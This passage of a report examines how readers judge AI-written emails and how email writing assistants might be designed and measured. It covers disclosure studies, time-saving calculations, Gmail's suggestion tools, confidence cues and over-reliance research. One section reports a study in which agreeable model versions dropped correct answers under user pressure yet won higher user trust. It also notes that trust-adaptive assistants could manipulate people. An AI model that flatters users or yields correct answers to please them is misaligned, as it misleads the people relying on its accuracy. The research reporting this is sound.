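The impressions are in standardised units, with zero as the average. Readers who didn't know whether AI was used judged the sender just as favourably as those who knew that a human had written the email. Using AI therefore seems to do little harm to readers' impressions of a sender as long as they don't think about whether it was used.

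Zhu and Molnar used the other three groups to estimate how suspicious people were. If p is the probability that readers give to AI having written the email, the impression under uncertainty should be:

(1 − p) × 0.39 + p × (−0.94) = 0.13

This gives a p of roughly 19 percent. The estimates for the individual emails were 14 percent for the cover letter, 18 percent for the thank-you message, and 24 percent for the nanny application.

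The researchers consider this naive, because 46 percent of participants had used AI to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks. But someone who used AI for one message may have written dozens without it, and editing with AI is different from letting it write everything. So a 19 percent probability that an email was fully AI-written may have been reasonable in November 2024, when they ran the experiment. Readers are probably more suspicious now that many more people use AI.

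In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) studied what readers do once they are suspicious. Their 69 participants, most of whom had or were working towards a doctorate, read summaries of machine-learning papers. The papers' authors wrote some of the summaries, a language model edited others, and the model wrote the rest. About half the participants knew how each summary had been produced, and the others had to guess.

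Participants correctly guessed how a summary had been written in 35 of 98 cases, about what chance would produce. They recognised only 3 of the 33 summaries the model had written, and thought humans had written 20 of the 33 without help. They looked for signs of AI in the style, and one blamed AI for complicated phrases that a human had written. Participants who knew the source paid more attention to substance, such as whether a summary included numbers.

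Akpinar and colleagues conclude that disclosure itself makes readers more trusting, even of summaries written entirely by AI, but their estimates show a clear difference only for summaries that a human had at least partly written. On a scale from −2 to 2, trust in human-written summaries was 0.38 among readers who guessed the source and 0.78 among those who knew it. For human summaries edited by AI, it was 0.28 and 0.83, and for summaries written entirely by AI, 0.51 and 0.54. This suggests that suspicion mostly lowered trust in texts that a human had at least partly written. The AI summaries came from a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, so current ones might do better.

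Most other research finds that disclosing AI use reduces trust. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) studied this effect in tasks ranging from communication to data analysis and art. In 13 experiments with over 5,000 participants, people consistently had less trust in someone who admitted to using AI, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. In the university's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*, the researchers write that hiding AI use and being exposed later reduces trust even more.

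The conflict with the summaries may arise because Akpinar and colleagues compared disclosure with a situation in which they had prompted readers to wonder about AI. Disclosing AI use can reassure readers who already suspect it but alarm those who had not considered it. Readers of a research summary may also care more about whether the research is good than whether the summary's author is sincere.

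### Routine messages and impersonal ones

Readers' trust in AI-written messages does not seem to depend on how predictable the task is, at least not in the way people propose for senders. The examples below show why it is easy to think it does.

| | Impersonal | Personal |
|---|---|---|
| Routine for the sender | The monthly headcount figure | Congratulations to a team |
| Novel for the sender | An analysis of a new regulation | Condolences to a colleague whose child has died |

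Readers' objections to AI seem to depend more on how personal a message is than on how novel it is. They object to AI more in the condolences, which are personal and novel, than in the headcount figure, which is neither. They also object to it in the congratulations, which are personal but routine, and the Japanese experiment suggests that they have no special objection to it in an impersonal analysis. This evidence is indirect, since none of these experiments varied how routine a message was while keeping it equally personal.

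Senders and readers will often agree about which messages AI should write. Many people want to write personal texts themselves because they feel ownership of them, and people generally prefer humans to AI where they expect personal treatment. Both sides may therefore be happy for AI to write a headcount report but not a condolence message.

Readers could still have reason to be wary of AI in novel work, because they may have to do the checking that the sender skipped. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 38 percent of US desk workers said they had received poor AI-generated work, or "workslop". These workers estimated that dealing with it took them 3.4 hours a month. Checking a regulatory analysis would probably take a vice president longer than checking a quarterly report.

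People are most likely to disagree about messages that are routine only for the writer, such as a head of department's letters to retiring colleagues.

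## Designing writing assistants for routine and novel requests

An AI draft of an email saves time only if prompting, checking and fixing take less time than writing the email without AI. People can gain more from a draft they trust less than from one they trust more, if the email would take long enough to write without AI. The gain also depends on the consequences of any mistakes they miss.

### When handing over a draft pays

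The expected saving, in minutes, is:

saving = W − (P + C + r × R)

W is the time the person would need to write the email alone, P is the time spent prompting the assistant, and C is the time spent checking the draft. The draft needs repair with probability r, and a repair takes R minutes. The numbers below are invented.

| Request | Writing alone | Prompting | Checking | Expected repair | Saving |
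|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly report on a template | 40 | 2 | 5 | 0.1 × 10 = 1 | 32 |
| Regulatory analysis | 120 | 15 | 40 | 0.4 × 60 = 24 | 41 |
| Yes-or-no reply | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The project manager trusts the AI less with the analysis than with the report, because they expect the analysis to need repair four times as often. But an AI draft saves nine minutes more on the analysis, because writing it alone would take two hours, so lower trust need not mean less use. The manager might still feel that AI is more useful for the report, where it removes 80 percent of the work, compared with 34 percent for the analysis. Using AI for the yes-or-no reply saves no time, however much the manager trusts it.

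This calculation assumes that the manager finds every mistake. If some get through, the saving falls by m × L, where m is the extra chance of sending a mistake compared with writing alone, and L is the number of minutes a mistake costs everyone involved. Suppose m is 1 percent for the report and 10 percent for the analysis:

| Cost of a missed mistake (minutes) | Saving on the report | Saving on the analysis |
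|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 41 |
| 100 | 31 | 31 |
| 300 | 29 | 11 |
| 600 | 26 | −19 |

The ranking reverses when a missed mistake wastes more than 100 minutes, and above 410 minutes the manager should write the analysis without AI. If a team changes its launch plan because of a wrong statement about a regulation, it could easily lose that much time. People who use AI only for the report may therefore be right, because of the time they could lose to mistakes they miss. If the analysis were only background reading for a colleague, they would be giving up 41 minutes for little benefit.

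Checking takes more time than any other part of using AI for the analysis. Halving the checking time would save 20 minutes, while halving the chance of a repair would save 12. For the report, halving the checking time would save only two and a half minutes.

Actual savings can be smaller than such estimates suggest. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026), 47 people wrote two answers about a short story, one of them with an AI suggestion on the screen. Answers took about 15 minutes without a suggestion and, on average, three to five minutes longer with one, although this difference could be due to chance. Participants had not asked for the suggestion, and reading it took time.

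### How Gmail has used predictability

Google's early writing tools offered text only when they could predict what the user would write. *Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016) describes a system that suggested three short replies to an email, which users could send with one tap. One model estimated how likely the user was to answer the email from a phone. If the estimate was above a threshold, a second model chose the replies from a list of common phrases. The first model was meant to filter out newsletters and any emails with open-ended questions or sensitive topics. The system offered replies to about 11 percent of messages. *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* (2017) describes a later version, in which the first model estimated whether the user would type a short reply.

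Smart Reply helped with 10 percent of all replies that people sent from phones in Inbox, a Google email app. Participants in the email study often said that simple replies didn't need AI, but Smart Reply still saved a little effort because it required no prompting, users could check three words at a glance, and typing on a phone is slow.

The designers also left the decision to the user. Their model produced positive answers much more readily than negative ones, so they made sure that users usually saw a negative one too. For "Can you join tomorrow's meeting?", the suggestions were "Sure, I'll be there", "Yes, I can" and an apology for not being able to come. When the designers turned off the part of the system that kept the three replies different, users clicked on suggestions about 7.5 percent less often.

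Kannan and colleagues thought it might be worth showing suggestions slightly too often, because an unused suggestion inconveniences the user very little. That may not be true of longer drafts. Someone who reads a two-page analysis before rejecting it has lost several minutes, and may have trouble forgetting how the AI framed the problem.

Smart Compose, which completes sentences as people type, used a similar threshold. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Gmail Smart Compose*, measured the model's confidence in a suggestion by the probability it gave to the words, adjusted for length. For a suggestion of n words, this is roughly:

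confidence = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

Here p₁ is the probability of the first word, p₂ is the probability of the second word given the first, and so on. A suggestion whose words have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 therefore scores higher than one with 0.9, 0.3 and 0.4. The researchers chose the threshold according to how often they wanted suggestions to appear, so a suggestion could pass it without meeting a fixed standard of accuracy. In tests of one of their larger models, one-word suggestions matched what the person wrote 85 percent of the time, while five-word suggestions were an exact match 44 percent of the time.

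The probability score measures how predictable a few words are, not whether they are true. It works well for phrases such as "I look forward to", but it may also be high for "The figures are attached" in an email with no attachment.

Current assistants write whole emails. In November 2026, Google announced that it was expanding its AI assistant, Gemini, to more Gmail users in organisations that use its Workspace software (Google, 2026). *Google brings Gemini email summaries and writing tools to more Gmail users* (Sood, 2026) reports that the expansion covers summaries of long threads and the "Help me write" tool, which drafts and improves emails. Personal accounts and some Workspace customers already had both features. *More Gmail users can now use Gemini to skim through work emails* (Mehta, 2026) describes another tool, Gmail Live, which answers spoken questions with details from several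 email threads. Gmail Live began to reach English-speaking Workspace users in the United States in October.

*Gmail Turned On AI for Your Whole Team. Decide Where It Stays* (Alamo, 2026) reports that the summaries and drafting tool are on by default and that each user can turn them off. Alamo advises business owners to choose a default for the whole company instead. Either way, a single switch is a crude way to handle differences between requests. The same project manager may want a draft of the quarterly report, a list of questions about the regulation, and no help with a letter to a retiring colleague.

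### Deciding when to offer a draft

Lai and colleagues propose that assistants offer help when an email would take a lot of effort to answer, because effort best predicted their participants' choices. They suggest estimating effort from the length of the thread, the variety of recipients, and whether the sender's questions need more than a confirmation. They consider detecting effort an open problem and have not tried the idea in a working email program.

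The length of a message is a poor guide to the effort its reply needs, since a long thread can end with a question that needs a two-word answer and a one-line email can ask for a week of analysis. Even a perfect measure of effort would supply only W in the calculation above, leaving out checking and repair. The regulatory analysis, for example, takes a lot of effort but is also slow to check. A better rule would be to offer a draft when the expected saving is large, which would include Smart Reply's one-tap answers as well as some long reports. But estimating the saving requires data on checking and repair, which few organisations are likely to have when they start using an assistant.

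Another proposal is for the assistant to offer no suggestion when it lacks the necessary information. Participants in the email study seem to have thought about this without prompting, since 28 percent of their final reflections mentioned whether the data were available. Companies have tried related policies with real users. Smart Reply offered nothing for most emails, and the customer support AI made no suggestions on topics with too little training data. But both systems used general signs that a suggestion would be poor or useless, and did not check whether a particular fact was missing.

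An assistant that shows nothing when a request is unfamiliar withholds help where people may need it most, and leaves them guessing whether it failed or had nothing to add. Showing nothing also makes little sense when someone has clicked a button to ask for a draft. The assistant could write what it can and leave a visible gap, such as "[headcount after last week's move: not found]". To do that, it has to detect which information is missing, and language models tend to overestimate what they can do.

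For a novel request, the assistant could also ask questions before it writes. Before drafting the regulatory analysis, it might ask which version of the launch plan is current and whether the legal team has commented. If the manager spends five minutes answering, and the answers lower the chance of a 60-minute repair from 40 to 25 percent, they save an average of 0.15 × 60 = 9 minutes of repair, for a net gain of four minutes. If answering takes ten minutes, the manager loses one minute on average. Good answers could also prevent mistakes that the manager would otherwise miss, which might matter more than the time.

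The manager may not know the answers, though. People who expected a finished draft may also find questions annoying, which the email study did not test. Questions seem least useful for routine requests, where last quarter's email already contains most of the answers.

### Making drafts easier to check

When a draft builds on an earlier email, the assistant could tell the user which one. Lai and colleagues suggest an offer such as "I can draft this using your previous response", followed by the name of the similar email. They expect this to show people that the work will be easy and make them more confident in the draft. They based the idea on written comments about templates and did not test it.

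Greater confidence in a draft is an improvement only if the draft is accurate. If the company has changed its definition of a delayed project since last quarter, naming last quarter's report could make people trust a wrong figure. A link to the earlier email, with the changed figures highlighted, would at least make it easy to compare the draft with that email. Welzel and Vincent describe earlier research in which explanations increased people's trust in both correct and incorrect AI answers, whereas clickable sources made people more likely to rely on correct answers and less likely to accept incorrect ones. However, those participants were judging answers to questions rather than drafts, and an AI can also invent its sources.

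Links to sources can make checking quicker. Another experiment that Welzel and Vincent describe found that explanations reduced over-reliance only when they made it easier or more worthwhile to check the AI's answer. In a quarterly report, an assistant could link each figure to its source spreadsheet, so the manager could check ten figures in a minute or two instead of searching for each one.

For the regulatory analysis, the manager could use such links to confirm what the draft includes, but not to find what it leaves out. A list of the documents and sections the assistant looked at would help somewhat, because the manager might notice that one is missing, but the list could also look more thorough than it is.

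Lai and colleagues also suggest showing how confident the assistant is. People in the insurance experiment reacted to such information, and Welzel and Vincent cite research in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to rely on incorrect answers, though the effect depended on the wording. But a score for a whole email is hard to use, because "85 percent confident" might mean that the assistant is unsure about one date or that it may have misunderstood the question. Marking the uncertain date would be more useful, if the assistant can identify it.

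Confidence scores are also not enough to prevent over-reliance. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) showed participants the AI's confidence with every answer. Even so, when doctors trusted the AI a lot, they accepted 26 percent of its wrong diagnoses in cases where they had first chosen a different one, compared with 8 percent when they trusted it less.

### Adjusting to the user's trust

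Srinivasan and Thomason tested whether an assistant can correct for such differences. Doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms, and lay people answered school science questions. Each participant solved 30 problems. For each problem, they chose an answer, saw the AI's answer, chose again, and learned which answer was correct. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

The adaptive version of the assistant added an explanation supporting its answer when trust was below 5, and reasons its answer might be wrong when trust was above 8. The researchers tested this version with a simulated AI and then with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, which helped 60 lay people with the science questions. The table shows the results with the real model.

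| | Ordinary assistant | Adaptive assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected correct answers when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Accepted wrong answers when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Final answers correct when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

With the simulated AI, showing supporting explanations every time worked less well than showing them only when trust was low, and it made the doctors less accurate. Participants also had to wait 15 seconds before answering whenever they saw a supporting explanation, so some of the benefit may have come from the wait. In a separate test, a ten-second pause after the AI's answer reduced over-reliance among people with high trust. Showing people with low trust the message "The AI is thinking..." for ten seconds did not help.

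Doing the same for email would be hard. In the experiment, people rated their trust in the assistant after every problem, and they could judge it fairly because they saw the correct answers. Srinivasan and Thomason also tried to estimate trust from records of the interaction, such as how often the AI had recently been right. The best estimates correlated with people's ratings at only about 0.5 and were poor at detecting very high or low trust. An email program usually doesn't even have a record of whether its drafts were right.

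High trust may also be deserved. If an assistant has produced 50 correct headcount emails, arguing against the next one would waste the user's time. Adjusting to both the user's trust and the assistant's record on that type of request would make more sense, but none of these experiments tested that. Srinivasan and Thomason point out that trust may need no correction when the AI is much more accurate than the user. They also warn that a system that adjusts to trust could manipulate people, and they recommend telling users that it is modelling their trust.

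### Slowing people down

Friction means making people pause before they accept what an AI produces. A ten-second pause on each of 200 routine drafts a month adds up to about 33 minutes, so it would save time overall if it prevented one mistake that would have wasted 100 minutes. Routine drafts may need the pause most, since people may check familiar work less. But users may soon learn to look at another window during the pause instead of checking the draft.

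Asking people to decide before they see the AI's advice is a stronger form of friction, but it can increase over-reliance. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) had about 300 people judge whether university students were likely to graduate or drop out. Half saw the AI's prediction immediately, and the other half made their own judgement first. People who judged first had about 1.6 times higher odds of accepting the AI's wrong predictions. The researchers had expected to confirm an earlier experiment, which found that judging first reduced over-reliance.

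The researchers suggest that people who had already worked on a case were more open to the AI's suggestion. The pause that worked in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment came after people had seen the answer. This suggests that a pause before sending a draft may be safer than making people write notes before they get one, although neither study involved writing. Notes might still help with a regulatory analysis by giving the writer something to compare the draft with.

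Welzel and Vincent built a gentler tool for writing. People paste the AI text they have used into a side panel, and bars show how closely their own text resembles it in wording, structure and tone. Four students tried the tool while thinking aloud. One noticed that a bar "jumped up right when I copied and pasted something in there", and another tried to make the bars go down. After seeing the bars, a third student concluded that they "could rely more on it". The tool can therefore make people more aware of how much AI text they use, but the test was far too small to show whether their writing improves.

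Similarity is also a poor sign of over-reliance. A correct quarterly report should closely resemble a correct AI draft, and a rewritten analysis can repeat the AI's mistake in different words. The similarity bars seem most useful to people who want a text to sound like them. In the main experiment, people's writing resembled the AI's more when they received a full answer than an outline. But the full answer always came with an analytical task and the outline with a creative one, so the task could also explain the difference.

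*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that people used less AI text after seeing a chart of the AI's supposed values, such as how important it considered family, work and religion. In the experiment, 149 people in India and the United States wrote two short texts with autocomplete suggestions. AI wrote 24 percent of the text for people who saw the chart just before writing and filled in a survey about their own values only afterwards, compared with 36 percent for people who never saw the chart. In two other groups, which took the survey first, the reduction was smaller and could be due to chance.

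Some participants wrote about topics such as their favourite food, where using their own words has obvious value. Others had to ask their boss for two weeks' leave, and they mostly gave vague reasons, such as a family emergency, with or without the chart. The experiment also contained no factual mistakes for people to catch. It therefore shows that people can be led to rely on AI less, but not that they would rely on it more appropriately.

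### Why approval and acceptance are poor targets

It is risky for a company to skip these questions and keep whichever version of an assistant its users like best. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) shows why. It compares four versions of the same language model, GPT-5.4-mini. One was told to put accuracy before agreement, two were told to agree with users to a moderate or extreme degree, and one received no special instructions. In one test, a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. The table shows how often each version ended up with the correct one.

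| Version | Correct after being challenged |
|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% |
| No special instructions | 59.6% |
| Moderately agreeable | 44.7% |
| Extremely agreeable | 8.7% |

On ordinary knowledge questions without such pressure, all four versions were about equally accurate.

The researchers then had 200 people each discuss policy questions with one of the versions. On a five-point scale, people rated their trust in the accuracy-first version at 3.73, compared with 4.26 for the version without special instructions. They also found it less respectful and less satisfying than each of the others. A company that chose by these ratings would reject the version that best stuck to correct answers.

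Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, and people may have disliked how the accuracy-first version expressed disagreement, so the result doesn't mean that people prefer wrong answers. Still, it casts some doubt on using trust ratings as a measure of quality.

Approval was also a poor guide to which version would produce better emails. In a separate experiment, 198 people wrote a complaint about a wrong order and another about noisy neighbours, got feedback from one of the versions, and revised their drafts. People who used the accuracy-first version added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 for those who used the moderately agreeable one. But the quality of the final emails, which another AI graded, did not clearly differ between versions. These emails were short and fairly standard. Honest criticism might matter more for a regulatory analysis, where a writer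 who hears only praise could send a draft with a serious gap.

Acceptance rates, which measure the share of an assistant's suggestions that people accept, can be a poor measure of how much AI text they use. In the experiment with the values chart, people who never saw the chart accepted only about 9 percent of suggestions, yet AI wrote 36 percent of their text. New suggestions appeared constantly as people typed, so they could ignore most of them and still use a lot of AI text. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. Among Americans, the group that saw the chart just before writing accepted a slightly larger share of suggestions than the group without it, but AI wrote 11 percent of their text, compared with 22 percent for the other group. Each group had only about 20 people, so the difference in acceptance could be due to chance.

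A company can raise an assistant's acceptance rate by making it offer less help. If people accept 30 of an assistant's 100 suggestions, and the assistant then offers only ten greetings, of which people accept nine, the rate rises from 30 to 90 percent but the assistant is much less useful. Lai and colleagues recommend learning from which suggestions people accept, how long they consider each one, and how often they overrule them, but none of these signals shows whether a draft was right.

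### What to measure instead

The delegation calculation suggests recording, for each type of request, the mistakes left in what people send, the edits they make and the time they spend checking. The invented figures below compare two versions of an assistant on 100 novel requests.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts sent without changes | 70 | 40 |
| Checking and editing time per draft | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
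| Emails sent with a mistake | 15 | 3 |
| Total cost if a mistake costs 100 minutes | 2,000 minutes | 1,800 minutes |

Version A has the higher acceptance rate and takes less time to use. Version B is better if a mistake takes more than about 83 minutes to correct, perhaps because it marks uncertain claims and people stop to check them. A company that chooses Version B for novel requests might still reasonably choose Version A for routine ones, where mistakes are usually quicker to correct.

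Each measure is ambiguous by itself. A short checking time can mean the draft was easy to verify or that nobody read it. Many edits can mean the draft was bad or that the writer wanted to sound more like themselves, so it helps to separate corrections of fact from changes of style. Mistakes are the hardest to count, because recipients report only those they notice. A company could have someone who knows the subject check a random sample of sent emails, including some that people wrote without AI for comparison.

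A company could record whether the person answering a request has dealt with a similar one before, instead of sorting requests by topic. The assistant could estimate this by searching that person's account for similar emails, and occasionally ask the person whether the estimate is right.

A company could test whether drafts save time by offering them for a random selection of suitable requests and comparing the results with those for the rest. If people choose when to use AI, they will use it mainly for requests where they expect it to help, and the drafts will look more useful than they would be for other requests. Novel requests are rare, so it may take months to collect enough of them.

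Companies should also ask people how much they trust the assistant, because distrust can explain why a good tool goes unused. But the answers are a poor measure of how much people rely on it. In Spillner and colleagues' experiment, the correlation between reported trust and agreement with the AI was only 0.25.

Employers could easily use detailed records of how long employees spend on each email to monitor them, and someone has to read sent emails to check them for mistakes. When Google built Smart Reply, its engineers could inspect only aggregated statistics about anonymised sentences, which protected users but made the system harder to check. A company could collect this information less intrusively by asking volunteers to submit emails for review and reporting checking times only for groups. However, the volunteers may be more careful than their colleagues, in which case the company would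 underestimate how many mistakes people send.
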